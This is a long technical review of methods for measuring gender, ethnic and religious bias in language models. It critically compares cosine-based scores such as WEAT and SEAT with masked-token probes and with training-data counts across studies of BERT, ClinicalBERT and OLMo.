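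Schröder and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no cosine-based score entirely captures the biases in a model, but in 2023 that such scores can capture biases quite well in this setting. Yet the two studies' results for gender are almost the same when the 2021 R-squared values are converted to r. WEAT's R-squared of 0.4 becomes an r of 0.63, compared with 0.64 for SEAT in 2023. Direct Bias's R-squared of 0.1 becomes 0.32, compared with 0.35 in 2023. Much of the apparent improvement comes from reporting r instead of R-squared.

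They also argue that the scores agree better than in earlier work because every score used the same test sentences. This is plausible, but they did not test mismatched sentences for comparison, and using the same sentences did not help Direct Bias with religion.

### What the 2023 correlations measure

Schröder and colleagues present their correlations in two figures, one for word-level scores and one for set-level scores. The figures have 22 entries in common, such as the correlation between SEAT and the training text for gender, and all of them match to two decimal places. The two kinds of score should not give the same correlations, and they write that the set-level ones are slightly lower. At least one figure must therefore contain results for the wrong kind of score.

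It's hard to tell which. The close match with the word-level results from 2021 suggests that the shared entries are word-level. But the clustering and classification tests produce only one result per model, so the figure that includes them presumably compares whole models. The average minority share was between about 21% and 29% in all 16 distributions, so the models differed little in overall gender bias. An r of 0.64 therefore means that SEAT could pick up quite small differences between models if the entries are set-level, or that it could roughly rank occupations within a model if they are word-level.

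The reference measure for these correlations is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ignores which group has the majority. For gender, this discards most of the variation in the male shares that Schröder and colleagues planted. Only about a tenth to a fifth of that variation comes from how far the shares are from 50%, and the rest comes from which gender has the majority. A score could therefore get the direction right for every occupation and still have a low correlation with this reference.

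This might explain why the probe itself had a correlation of only 0.64 for gender, although the models had to reach 0.85 in the earlier check or be the best of five attempts. The check used each group's share, so it took direction into account. If the correlation between planted and predicted male shares is 0.9, the correlation between their distances from 50% would be only about 0.6 with ratios like these. Schröder and colleagues consider the probe's moderate correlations a limitation and suggest training on more data, but the models may have learned the gender ratios better than these correlations indicate.

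SEAT's word-level score is positive for one gender and negative for the other, and each occupation's majority gender was chosen at random. The signed score should therefore have almost no correlation with a reference measure that ignores which gender the bias favors. To get a word-level correlation of 0.64, Schröder and colleagues presumably either took the score's absolute value or compared the signed score with the male or female shares.

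### Word groups taken from the answer

To measure bias at the set level with SEAT, GWEAT or Gonen and Goldberg's tests, a researcher must first sort the occupations into stereotypical groups. Schröder and colleagues sorted them using the planted shares. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the shares, to imitate a researcher with imperfect knowledge, and then assigned each occupation to the group with the highest noisy share.

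This avoids the mismatched lists of the 2021 study but gives these scores information about the quantity they are supposed to recover. The noise misplaces occupations with a slight planted bias much more often than those with a strong one. If each group's share gets its own noise, an occupation that is 60% female ends up in the male group about 32% of the time, compared with 3% for one that is 90% female. The groups are therefore more accurate in a model with stronger planted biases, which can raise the score even if the vectors are no more biased.

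For gender, SEAT and the neighbour test had higher correlations with the training text than with the probe, as we would expect if information leaked in this way. Without a leak, they should follow what the model learned more closely than what was in the text, because both scores are computed from the model. They also had a correlation of 0.83 with each other, which may partly come from using the same groups. GWEAT used the same kind of groups but doesn't show the pattern, so the pattern doesn't prove a leak. Direct Bias and RIPA don't need groups, so their correlations don't have this problem.

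A cleaner test would use groups from an independent source. For example, a researcher could sort the occupations by their unmasking bias on half of the templates and compute the scores on the other half. The sorting would still use information about the model, but the researcher could get it without seeing the training text.

### Do the scores give the same result twice?

Both studies trained five models on each distribution to check whether a score stays similar across repeated training runs. The table shows the average relative difference in score between models trained on the same distribution, where 0.10 means 10%.

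| Score | Gender, 2021 | Gender, 2023 | Ethnicity, 2023 | Religion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasking bias | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| SAME | 0.12 | | | |
| WEAT (2021) or SEAT (2023) | 0.15 | 1.36 | | |
| Direct Bias | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| RIPA | | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

WEAT looked fairly stable in Schröder and colleagues' 2021 study and SEAT looked very unstable in their 2023 study. The two scores use the same formula, but the studies compared different things. In 2021, they checked whether the standard deviation of all the word scores in a model stayed the same from one model to the next. Two models could pass this test even if the most male occupation in one were the most female in the other. In 2023, they compared the word scores themselves, which is closer to what a user of these scores would want to know.

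They attribute SEAT's high figure partly to its low scores, since a small change in a score near zero is a large relative change. But they also found that the score's sign often changed, so the same occupation leaned male in one model and female in another. Direct Bias can't change sign because it takes absolute values, which gives it an advantage in this comparison.

Frequent sign changes are compatible with SEAT's correlation of 0.64. If SEAT had this correlation with the planted male shares in every model, and its errors were independent between models, the scores from two models would correlate with each other at only 0.41. If the scores were also normally distributed, they would disagree on the direction of the bias for more than a third of the occupations. Averaging the scores over several retrained models would reduce this error, but most people who want to test a model have only one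 trained version of it.

The 2021 study also tested how much the set-level scores change with fewer occupations. For each model, Schröder and colleagues computed each score on a random half of the occupation list, compared it with the score for the full list, and repeated this 100 times. They divided the average difference by the score's possible range.

| Score | Average difference |
|---|---|
| MAC | 0.0010 |
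| SAME | 0.0016 |
| Stereotype | 0.0016 |
| Direct Bias | 0.0018 |
| Skew | 0.0022 |
| WEAT effect size | 0.0397 |

They conclude that WEAT is far less robust than the others, probably because it splits the occupations into two lists. But measuring changes as a fraction of each score's possible range exaggerates the difference, because WEAT scores cover much more of their range. SAME ranges from 0 to 1, but random vectors in BERT would score only about 0.03. If a typical score is close to that, a change of 0.0016 is about 5% of it. WEAT's average change is about 4% of its 4-unit range, or 0.16, which is 16% of an effect size of 1. WEAT would still be less stable, but by a factor of about three rather than 25.

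MAC was the most stable score in this test, even though it had no relation with the planted bias.

### Did the design favour the probe?

The probe did better than the cosine-based scores in most of these comparisons, but the design favored it. The 2021 study used only models in which the probe matched the training ratios. The 2023 study retrained a model up to five times if the match was too weak, and kept the best attempt. It makes sense to exclude models that failed to learn the planted bias, because no score could find it there, but selecting them by the probe's results guarantees that the probe does well. Keeping only models in which SAME matched the ratios would have favored SAME instead. The results therefore show how well cosine-based scores do when the probe can detect the bias, but they aren't a fair measure of how much better the probe is.

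The training method favours the probe too. BERT's developers hid words of all kinds, whereas both studies hid only the words that stand for a group. Schröder and colleagues did this so that the model would learn to infer these words, which is the same task the probe tests. The model could fill the blank correctly without placing "nurse" closer to "she". If the training had also hidden the occupations, the model would have had to predict "nurse" from "she" as well, which might have changed the occupations' vectors more. These two studies don't show whether cosine-based scores would do better after such training.

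The original BERT may also be a source of error. A few thousand or tens of thousands of new sentences are few compared with the text it was first trained on, so traces of the old stereotypes probably remain in its vectors. For example, the vector for "nurse" might still lean slightly female even if the planted ratio is 80% male. A cosine-based score could then measure the vector correctly and still not match the planted bias. Subtracting each occupation's score in the original BERT from its score after retraining would remove some of this error, leaving only the change caused by the planted text.

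Other features of the design make the task easier for cosine-based scores than it would be in practice: the sentences are short, each links an occupation directly to a group, and the planted biases are often strong. Natural text contains far more indirect associations. A score might do better or worse after ordinary training than it does here.

### Does a model encode ethnicity along one direction?

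The probe's correlation with the training text was about the same for all three kinds of bias, so the models seem to have learned the ethnic and religious ratios about as well as the gender ratios. But Direct Bias and RIPA did much worse on ethnicity and religion than on gender. Schröder and colleagues suggest that BERT may represent a contrast between two groups linearly, as these scores assume, but represent more than two groups in a more complex way.

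This could mean that the representation is linear but needs more than one direction. Four groups whose vectors are equally far apart form a tetrahedron, and no single direction can capture more than a third of the differences between them. With five such groups, the limit is a quarter. A score that used too few directions would miss much of the bias, but adding directions would fix it. The result could also mean that the groups lie along curves or in scattered clusters, so that no set of directions describes them well. Cosine-based scores would then need a different approach.

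The neighbour test gives some indirect evidence because it doesn't assume any direction. For ethnicity, its correlation with bias in the training text was 0.49, compared with 0.17 for Direct Bias. But the neighbour test also used word groups based on the planted shares, and its correlation for religion was only 0.18.

The words chosen for each group may also matter. Pronouns form a consistent contrast, but the words for ethnicity and religion included names of places and buildings. The difference between "africa" and "europe" reflects geography and many other things besides ethnicity. A direction computed from such words may capture ethnicity poorly even if the model represents ethnicity linearly.

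The explanation also seems to conflict with other research. In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026) note that the literature on fairness and explainable AI suggests linear methods should be able to learn both gender and ethnicity. They add that few papers have combined the two fields.

A direct test would be to train a linear model and a non-linear model to predict the planted shares from the vectors of some occupations, then test both on the rest. If the linear model succeeded, the vectors would contain the information in linear form, and the scores would be using the wrong directions or too few of them. If only the non-linear model succeeded, this would support Schröder and colleagues' explanation. If both failed, the vectors might not contain the planted bias in a usable form, even though the language model can fill in the blanks. With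 100 occupations and vectors of 768 numbers, either model could easily fit noise, so the test would need many more occupations.

A simpler experiment would plant a bias between just two ethnic groups, using the same templates and group words. If Direct Bias then did as well as it does for gender, the number of groups would be the likely cause of its poor results for ethnicity. If it still did poorly, the group words would be a more likely explanation, and replacing the place names with words for people could test that.

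## Do masked-token scores follow the training data?

Researchers judge cosine-based scores against masked-token probes and bias in the training text. If these two references disagree, a cosine-based score can't match both. Researchers can test whether they agree by changing the training text and seeing if the masked-token scores change with it.

### Eleven mixes of male and female sentences

In *Comparing Intrinsic Gender Bias Evaluation Measures without using Human Annotated Examples* (2023), Masahiro Kaneko, Danushka Bollegala and Naoaki Okazaki collected two million news sentences containing a male word such as "he" or "father" and two million containing a female word, leaving out sentences with both. From these they built 11 training sets, in which the share of male sentences rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and trained a copy of BERT further on each. They repeated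 this with ALBERT and with sentences from books, which gave four series of 11 models.

They then computed five masked-token scores for every model and correlated each score with the share of male sentences. The last two columns of the table show how well the same scores identify the CrowS-Pairs sentence pairs that most annotators considered biased. Chance is 0.5.

| Score | BERT, news | BERT, books | ALBERT, news | ALBERT, books | BERT, annotators | ALBERT, annotators |
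|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability bias score (templates) | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.14 | | |
| StereoSet | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| AUL | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| AULA | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

For BERT, both methods put the four sentence-pair scores in the same order. For ALBERT, only the positions of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs differ. Kaneko and colleagues conclude that their method ranks scores almost as human annotation does, without the cost of annotators. This support is modest, because the order of four scores would match by chance one time in 24, and AUL and AULA are so similar that they were likely to rank next to each other anyway.

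The correlations themselves are low and very uncertain. With 11 models, the 95% confidence interval around BERT's 0.42 runs from about −0.24 to 0.81. A correlation has to be slightly above 0.60 to be statistically significant with so few models, so at most one of the twenty in the table is. (The paper calls its coefficient "Pearson's rank correlation", which mixes up two measures. A true rank correlation would have a slightly wider interval.)

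If the four series are independent, pooling them gives AULA an average correlation of about 0.45, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.68, so AULA probably follows the mix to some extent. The average correlation for the log probability bias score is 0.16, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.46, which is compatible with no relation.

### Why a good score could ignore the mix

The raw probabilities followed the mix of male and female training sentences much more closely. To check that the training had worked, Kaneko and colleagues had the news-trained models fill the blank in "[blank] is a writer" and similar sentences about gender-neutral occupations. The original BERT gave "he" an average probability of 0.48 and "she" 0.28. After training on equal numbers of male and female sentences, both were close to 0.5. As the share of male sentences grew, the probability of "he" rose and that of "she" fell.

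The models had learned the mix, and a template probe could detect it. The log probability bias score uses the same kind of template but divides by each pronoun's prior probability, which removes most of what the experimenters had changed. In the earlier invented example, the odds of "she" against "he" were 3 to 1 for "nurse" and 1 to 4 with the occupation hidden, which gave a score of 2.48. Suppose that training on more female sentences multiplies both odds by four, making them 12 to 1 and 1 to 1. The unmasking bias of "nurse" towards "she" rises from 0.75 to 0.92, but the log probability bias score stays at 2.48.

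The mix mainly changes skew, which this score is meant to correct for, so the low correlations don't show that the score is inaccurate, although Kaneko and colleagues interpret them that way.

The sentence-pair scores have a related problem, because the more stereotypical sentence is about a man in some pairs and about a woman in others. A general shift towards male words raises the score for the first kind of pair and lowers it for the second. If the test set had equal numbers of both and the shift affected them equally, even a perfect stereotype score would not correlate with the mix. A positive correlation may therefore partly reflect an imbalance in the test sentences.

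A better test of stereotype is to set a separate gender ratio for each occupation in the training text, as Schröder and colleagues did. Masked-token probabilities followed the text in their models, although the researchers selected the models partly for this agreement.

### BERT models trained on different corpora

Artificial mixes are simpler than real text, where many biases occur together. For *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained BERT from scratch in four sizes, from 11 to 110 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). They trained each size on English Wikipedia, on CC-100 (a large sample of web pages), and on both together.

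One study measured gender bias as the size of the log probability bias score for 28 occupations. As models got larger, bias rose slightly in those trained on Wikipedia, seemed to fall in those trained on CC-100, and showed no consistent trend in those trained on both. If larger models reproduce their training text more faithfully, this would suggest that Wikipedia is more stereotyped than CC-100.

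To check, Ali and colleagues compared how often each occupation occurs with male and female pronouns in the two corpora. "Professor" and "teacher" occurred with male pronouns significantly more often in Wikipedia, while "nurse" and "teacher" occurred with female pronouns more often in CC-100. They flagged five differences in all. But they made 56 comparisons (28 occupations, each with two sets of pronouns), and chance would cross their threshold in one direction or the other about 10% of the time, so we would expect five or six differences even if the corpora were identical. The differences for "professor" and "teacher" are too large to be chance, but the wider pattern is unclear.

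Ali and colleagues also suggest that Wikipedia's surplus of biographies of men may explain the result. But a general surplus of male pronouns should mostly cancel out in a score that divides by the prior, so occupation-specific differences are a more likely explanation.

Their results for sentiment are clearer. They had the models complete sentences about roughly 50 groups, such as "Muslim people are [blank]", and measured how negative the completions were. Models trained on CC-100 gave the most negative completions, those trained on Wikipedia gave the least negative, and those trained on both fell in between. Sentences mentioning these groups were also more negative in CC-100 than in Wikipedia for nearly every group. But Ali and colleagues trained each model for only 8,000 steps, far fewer than is usual for BERT, so fully trained models might give different results.

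Zhou, Camacho-Collados and Bollegala (2023), in *A Predictive Factor Analysis of Social Biases and Task-Performance*, seem to contradict the idea that training text matters. They computed AULA scores for 39 published masked models and tried to predict them from 30 features, including size, training method and corpora. For the general-purpose English models, the predictions had an R-squared of 0.594 on CrowS-Pairs and 0.652 on StereoSet. Leaving out all features that describe the training text changed these values to 0.631 and 0.607. Leaving out the training objectives made the predictions worse than guessing the average.

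This is weak evidence that the text is unimportant. Zhou and colleagues recorded only whether a model's training text included a given corpus, not how biased that corpus was. The features also overlap. RoBERTa, for example, differs from BERT both in its training text and in how it splits words into tokens. Without the corpus features, the tokenization features still distinguish the two families, so any effect of the text looks like an effect of tokenization.

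*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson, 2025) found the opposite for models that match images with text. The choice of training dataset was the strongest predictor of bias, and the model's architecture made little difference. This study measured bias with association tests on embeddings rather than masked-token probes, so the two studies differ in how they measure bias as well as in the kind of model.

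### Same text, different scores

A masked-token score changes even when the training text stays the same, so a perfect measure of bias in the text could not predict it exactly. In *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, Tang and Jiang (2022) used copies of BERT and RoBERTa that other researchers had trained from scratch and saved at many points during training. For 923 professions, they divided the probability of "he" by that of "she" in sentences such as "[blank] is a nurse".

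The analysis covered only the later part of training, when the models were no longer getting noticeably better at predicting words. The ratios still changed during this period. For RoBERTa, the standard deviation of a profession's ratio was between 21% and 95% of its average.

Part of this comes from using a ratio. If "he" has a probability of 0.90 and "she" falls from 0.05 to 0.02, the ratio jumps from 18 to 45, but the unmasking bias towards "he" only rises from 0.95 to 0.98. Dividing by the prior added more noise, because Tang and Jiang estimated it from a single template whose probabilities varied a lot between training runs.

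They also compared five BERT models trained with different random seeds, which set a model's starting values and other chance elements of training. Even when averaged over the later part of training, the professions' scores in two runs had a correlation of only about 0.60.

This limits how closely the scores can follow the text. Anything the text determines is common to both runs. If the rest is independent noise, about 60% of the variation in each run is shared, and the highest possible correlation between one run's scores and any property of the text is the square root of 0.60, or about 0.77. The limit is probably lower for a typical published model, which is a single snapshot rather than an average. Chance in training may also account for some of the low correlations in Kaneko and colleagues' experiment, since they trained only one model for each mix.

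Tang and Jiang found almost no relation between a profession's frequency and how much its score fluctuated. But they estimated frequencies from Google's collection of digitized books, not from the text that BERT and RoBERTa were trained on, so professions that are more common in the training text could still have steadier scores.

### From Dolma to OLMo

The makers of OLMo, a family of generative models, publish its training data, so researchers can compare it with what the models write. Thaler and colleagues compared gender ratios for 220 occupations in a sample of that data, the Dolma corpus, with those in over three million texts generated by three versions of OLMo 7B. The base version had learned only to predict the next word in Dolma. The SFT version was also trained on example instructions and answers, and the Instruct version on those plus people's or models' preferences between answers.

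The prompts, such as "On a typical day, the nurse ...", were neutral, positive or negative. The table shows the average distance from an even split between men and women and the average change in women's share compared with Dolma.

| | Distance from even split | Change in women's share |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma sample | 0.25 | |
| OLMo 7B (base) | 0.35 | −8.5 points |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 0.21 | +10.5 points |
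| OLMo 7B Instruct | 0.25 | +27.1 points |

Thaler and colleagues report a strong correlation across occupations between the base model's output and its training text, Dolma, so the model broadly reproduced the pattern in the data. They also conclude that it amplified the bias, because women's share was lower in the output than in Dolma in nearly every sector. The gap was 15.7 points in farming, fishing and forestry, and 14.1 in installation and repair.

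Some of this amplification may come from how Thaler and colleagues counted. They counted Dolma by sentence, but classified each of the model's answers as a whole and discarded those with words for both genders. If 30% of gendered words were female and each answer contained two such words, drawn independently, 9% of answers would be all female and 49% all male, so women's share of the remaining answers would be about 16%. The effect is much smaller in practice because the words in one answer often refer to the same person, but it is in the direction they found.

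The way a program picks words from a model's probabilities can also amplify bias. Many systems use a setting called temperature, and values below 1 make likely words even more likely. If "he" has a probability of 70% and "she" 30%, a temperature of 0.7 raises "he" to 77%. This can't be the main explanation, because Thaler and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 1, and the settings and type of prompt explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share.

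Further training changed women's overall share more than its pattern across occupations. Women's average share in Dolma was a little over a quarter, so an increase of 10.5 points brings it close to 39%, the share of female words near occupations in the SFT model's extra training data. But for installation and repair jobs, the female share in those data was 52%, and the SFT model still described women in such jobs slightly less often than Dolma did. The comparison with the base model is also imperfect, because Thaler and colleagues gave that model unfinished sentences to continue and gave the other two models questions and instructions.

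Gadhia and colleagues found a similar shift towards women in the newer OLMo 3, this time with no obvious source in the data. They asked the 7-billion-parameter model for stories about workers of unstated gender and compared four stages of its training. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers, 2.77 times as high after training on preferences, and 3.14 times as high after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If the base model wrote about a woman half the time, the later stages would do so about 70%, 73% and 76% of the time.

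Gadhia and colleagues conclude that word counts in the example answers don't explain the shift, because the answers had only slightly more female words than male ones and mostly male mentions of the tested occupations. But a small part of the training data may still have caused it. If most of the short stories about invented people had female characters, the model could learn to write about women in that kind of story without much effect on the overall counts. The base model also got a different prompt, which may account for part of the first increase. Occupational stereotypes remained throughout, with carpenters the least likely to be women and secretaries the most likely.

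### What a mismatch can mean

Suppose 70% of the gendered words near "nurse" in a corpus are female, and a masked-token probe gives "she" a share of 0.85. The model may have amplified the bias. But the probe could also be wrong, for example because its templates favour "she", or the count could have missed evidence, such as nurses with female names. If the probe gives 0.55 instead, the model may have reduced the bias, or the probe or the count could be wrong in the opposite direction.

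A masked-token model could plausibly amplify or damp the bias in its training text. A model trained to fill gaps does best if its probabilities match the proportions in the text, but it can't learn these separately for every word. For a rare occupation like "farrier", it has to rely partly on similar occupations, which may be more or less biased. Kaneko and colleagues found possible amplification in models trained on more than 80% male sentences, where the probability of "he" was higher than the share of male sentences. The cause is uncertain because that share is measured across all the training sentences, not just those that begin with a pronoun and name an occupation.

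*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) examines ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT trained further on hospital notes. Soetan inserted descriptions such as "Black female" into sentences from these notes and measured how they changed the probabilities of words like "refused" and "agitated". In 21 of 32 significant results, the probability changed in the opposite direction to the difference in word frequency between the two groups' notes. For example, "refused" was about twice as frequent in the notes of Black patients as in those of white patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for white men. Soetan attributes such mismatches to the model.

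Soetan concludes that the model amplifies bias rather than inheriting it from its text. There are several reasons to doubt this:

- A model that reverses a pattern is not amplifying it. Amplification would mean a larger difference in the same direction, which Soetan's method counts as agreement with the text.
- If the directions were unrelated, about half of the results would disagree. A split at least as uneven as 21 to 11 would occur by chance about 11% of the time.
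- Some of the word counts are tiny. All the frequencies for Asian patients are multiples of 4.76, which suggests that each step is a single occurrence, and the most frequent word occurred only eight times.
- Soetan took each patient's race from hospital records, whereas the model saw only the notes. If a note didn't mention the patient's race, the model had no direct way to link it to the wording.

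Soetan acknowledges that phrases like those in the test sentences may be rare in the notes, and that overall word frequencies ignore context.

Better measures of the text would rule out some explanations. For example, *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) identifies which groups a web text mentions and then classifies how positively or negatively it describes them. This goes beyond counting nearby words, but it would still miss text that affects a model indirectly. In GloVe, some of the articles that most influenced a bias score contained only synonyms of the words being tested.

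If several models trained on the same text all give "she" a share near 0.85, chance in training is not the cause of the gap. If the share stays there with many differently worded templates, the wording is probably not the cause either. To separate amplification from missed evidence, researchers would need to remove the indirect evidence, such as female names, retrain the model and see whether the gap closes. This is affordable for a small BERT model but very expensive for a generative model trained on trillions of words.

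## Do cosine-based scores and masked-token probes agree on unaltered models?

Cosine-based scores and masked-token probes often disagree on models as their developers released them. Both generally find gender bias in BERT, but they differ on which biases are strongest and which models are most biased. Much of this disagreement could come from the words, sentences and vectors that researchers chose, because the main comparisons did not hold all of these fixed.

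### Five association tests on BERT

In *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, Kurita and colleagues applied WEAT and the log probability bias score to BERT, using five of the tests that had revealed bias in GloVe. Each test pairs two lists of group words, such as male and female names, with two lists of topic words, such as careers and family. The table shows effect sizes, with an asterisk where the p-value was below 0.01.

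| Test | WEAT on GloVe | WEAT on BERT | Probe on BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.54* | 0.67 | 0.87* |
| White/Black, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.89* |
| Male/female, career/family | 1.81* | 0.50 | 1.13* |
| Male/female, maths/arts | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.85* |
| Male/female, science/arts | 1.25* | 0.88 | 0.96* |

WEAT detected no significant bias in BERT, while the masked-token probe detected it in all five tests. Kurita and colleagues conclude that either WEAT is ineffective for BERT or the method for extracting vectors needs more work.

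WEAT and the probe differ much less in effect size than in statistical significance, and for race WEAT's effect size is larger. The significance results differ because WEAT's test shuffles the group words and the probe's test shuffles the topic words. Only five of the African American names were in BERT's vocabulary, whereas the pleasant and unpleasant lists have 25 words each. An effect size of 1 gives a p-value of about 0.06 with five words per list and less than 0.001 with 25. WEAT also failed to detect the racial bias in GloVe with the shortened name lists, so its failure on BERT is weak evidence that it works worse there.

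Two of the probe's p-values also look too low. The maths and science tests have only eight topic words per list, so effect sizes of 0.85 and 0.96 should give p-values of about 0.045 and 0.03. The test may have counted the same word in several templates as separate items.

The two methods' results differ most clearly on the career test, where both methods had eight words per list to shuffle. But WEAT used names such as "John" and "Amy", while the probe used "he", "she", "boys", "girls", "men" and "women", so the difference could come from the words rather than the method.

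Kurita and colleagues also related the probe to pronoun resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. They trained a small classifier on BERT's vectors to decide whether a pronoun in a Wikipedia passage referred to one of two people or to neither. On average, it gave "neither" a probability of 13.9% for female pronouns and 11.5% for male ones, although the true share was about 10% for both. The classifier tended to be more likely to link a female pronoun to neither person when the probe rated the passage's topic as more male. The rank correlation was only 0.207, or about 4% of the variation in ranks, though they call it high. They did not compute WEAT for the same topics, so we can't tell whether a cosine-based score would have correlated more or less strongly with the classifier's results.

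### The probe with other words

In *Mind Your Bias*, Husse and Spitz (2022) repeated three of the probe's tests, first with Kurita and colleagues' short lists of group words, then with the original WEAT lists cut down to BERT's vocabulary, and finally with the full lists.

| Test | Original result | Short lists | Words in vocabulary | Full lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
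| White/Black | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Career/family | 1.13 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the short lists, only the racial result of the three remained significant. This was partly because Husse and Spitz had turned the topic words into adjectives where possible, so that "love" became "lovable". When they kept the nouns, the flower result rose to 0.63 and was significant again.

In a test of stereotypes about white men and Black women, replacing first names with phrases such as "African American woman" changed the probe's effect size from 0.36 to −0.76. The probe's results therefore depend heavily on word choice too, and when they disagree with a cosine-based score, the probe's results may be the inaccurate ones.

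### SEAT's inconsistent results

SEAT gave puzzling results even without a probe to compare it with. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) applied it to seven models that turn sentences into vectors. Two of their tests should give similar results, because one compares how men and women are associated with maths versus the arts, and the other replaces maths with science. For sentence vectors made by averaging GloVe vectors, both p-values were 0.00001. For BERT, the p-value was 0.00001 on the maths test and 0.14 on the science test. For the first GPT model, it was 0.89 on the maths test and 0.0001 on the science test.

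May and colleagues suggest two explanations. Templates such as "This is Katie" may carry more meaning than they seem to, or cosine similarity may be a poor measure of similarity in these models. BERT had fewer significant results than older models, but May and colleagues caution against concluding that it was less biased, because SEAT, like WEAT, cannot show the absence of bias.

The sentence-level p-values also need caution because SEAT treats "This is Katie" and "That is Katie" as separate items, which lowers the p-value without adding new names. In the racial test on averaged GloVe vectors, the effect size fell from 1.41 for single words to 0.52 for sentences, yet both results were highly significant.

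Some of the strangest results came from an error in the original code, which made ELMo, an early contextual model, process sentences letter by letter instead of word by word. After Husse and Spitz found and fixed the error, ELMo's effect size for gender and careers went from −0.38 to 1.38. The error did not affect BERT, but BERT's effect size on the same test also rose, from −0.34 to 1.05. Husse and Spitz attribute the changes for BERT to cleaned-up templates and differences between model versions. They call these changes slight, but this one is hard to call slight because it reverses the direction of the bias.

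### Four methods on eight tests

Husse and Spitz also compared the probe with three cosine-based methods on BERT. Two are versions of SEAT, one using a vector for the whole sentence and the other using the vector of the tested word within the sentence. The third, the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), replaces the templates with randomly chosen Reddit comments and averages the effect sizes over many samples.

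| Test | SEAT, sentence vector | SEAT, word vector | CEAT | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects, pleasantness | 0.93 | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| White/Black names, pleasantness | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Male/female names, career/family | 1.05 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Male/female names, occupations | 0.48 | 1.03 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Mental/physical illness, temporary/permanent | −0.06 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
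| Terms for disability, good/bad traits | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| White men/Black women, stereotypes | −0.53 | 1.49 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| White men/Black women, stereotypes specific to the combination | −0.54 | 1.38 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

All four methods show gender bias in the expected direction, but they differ on which biases are strongest. Across the eight tests, the probe's scores had a correlation of 0.23 with sentence-vector SEAT, −0.14 with word-vector SEAT and −0.12 with CEAT.

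Eight tests are too few to estimate these correlations well. The 95% interval around 0.23 runs from about −0.57 to 0.80. Leaving out the flower test alone would change the three correlations to 0.61, −0.04 and 0.34. That test may be unreliable because many flower and insect names are missing from BERT's vocabulary and the probe handles rare words badly.

When Husse and Spitz kept only statistically significant results, the probe's correlation rose to 0.77 with sentence-vector SEAT and 0.73 with CEAT. Too few results remained to calculate a correlation with word-vector SEAT. The higher correlations are weak evidence of agreement because they come from even fewer tests, which were chosen by their results.

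The cosine-based methods used a version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters, while the probe used one that does not. The two versions were trained separately, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the models. Overall, the cosine-based methods found more significant biases than the probe, the opposite of what Kurita and colleagues had found.

### Which vector the researcher reads

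BERT adds a marker to the start of every sentence, and SEAT normally uses that marker's vector to represent the whole sentence. Other researchers use the vector of the tested word. If BERT splits the word into several pieces, they use the first piece's vector or average the vectors of all the pieces.

Delobelle and colleagues tested how much this matters. They drew 20 random sets of occupations, computed SEAT for each set on one BERT model, and repeated this with six ways of extracting vectors. If two ways captured the same bias, they should agree on which sets are more biased. Some of the comparisons change only one choice at a time:

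| Choice that differs | Correlation |
|---|---|
| First piece of the word or average of all its pieces | 0.90 |
| Word in a template or on its own | 0.75 |
| Last layer or average of the first four layers | 0.73 |
| Word's own vector or start marker's vector, in the same templates | 0.45 to 0.53 |

The start marker makes the most difference. With 20 sets, the interval around 0.73 runs from about 0.43 to 0.89, so we can't tell whether the layer or the template matters more.

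SEAT is also more sensitive to wording when it uses the start marker's vector instead of the word's own. Delobelle and colleagues compared all 55 pairs of 11 templates, such as "This is the nurse" and "The nurse is here". 34 pairs correlated significantly with the word's own vector, all positively, compared with 20 with the start marker's vector, three of them negatively.

The results of Husse and Spitz support the same conclusion. In the first test of stereotypes about white men and Black women, word-vector SEAT gave an effect size of 1.49 and sentence-vector SEAT gave −0.53. With Reddit comments in place of templates, the sentence-vector result rose to 0.42, so the negative result probably comes from the method rather than a reversed stereotype in BERT. Across all eight tests, the correlation between sentence-vector and word-vector SEAT was −0.44 on BERT, but between 0.58 and 0.84 on the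 other four models, which don't use a start marker in this way.

These results weaken the argument against cosine-based scores that is based on SEAT results for sentence vectors. They do less to explain Kurita and colleagues' findings, because that study already used word vectors from BERT's final layer.

### Ranking five models

Delobelle and colleagues also compared scores across five released models: two sizes of BERT, a multilingual BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. They used the log probability bias score, CrowS-Pairs and three versions of SEAT, each with the words and templates from its original paper.

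| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Versions of SEAT with one another | 0.76 to 0.89 |
| CrowS-Pairs with versions of SEAT | 0.50 to 0.94 |
| Log probability bias score with versions of SEAT | −0.49 to −0.14 |
| Log probability bias score with CrowS-Pairs | 0.03 |

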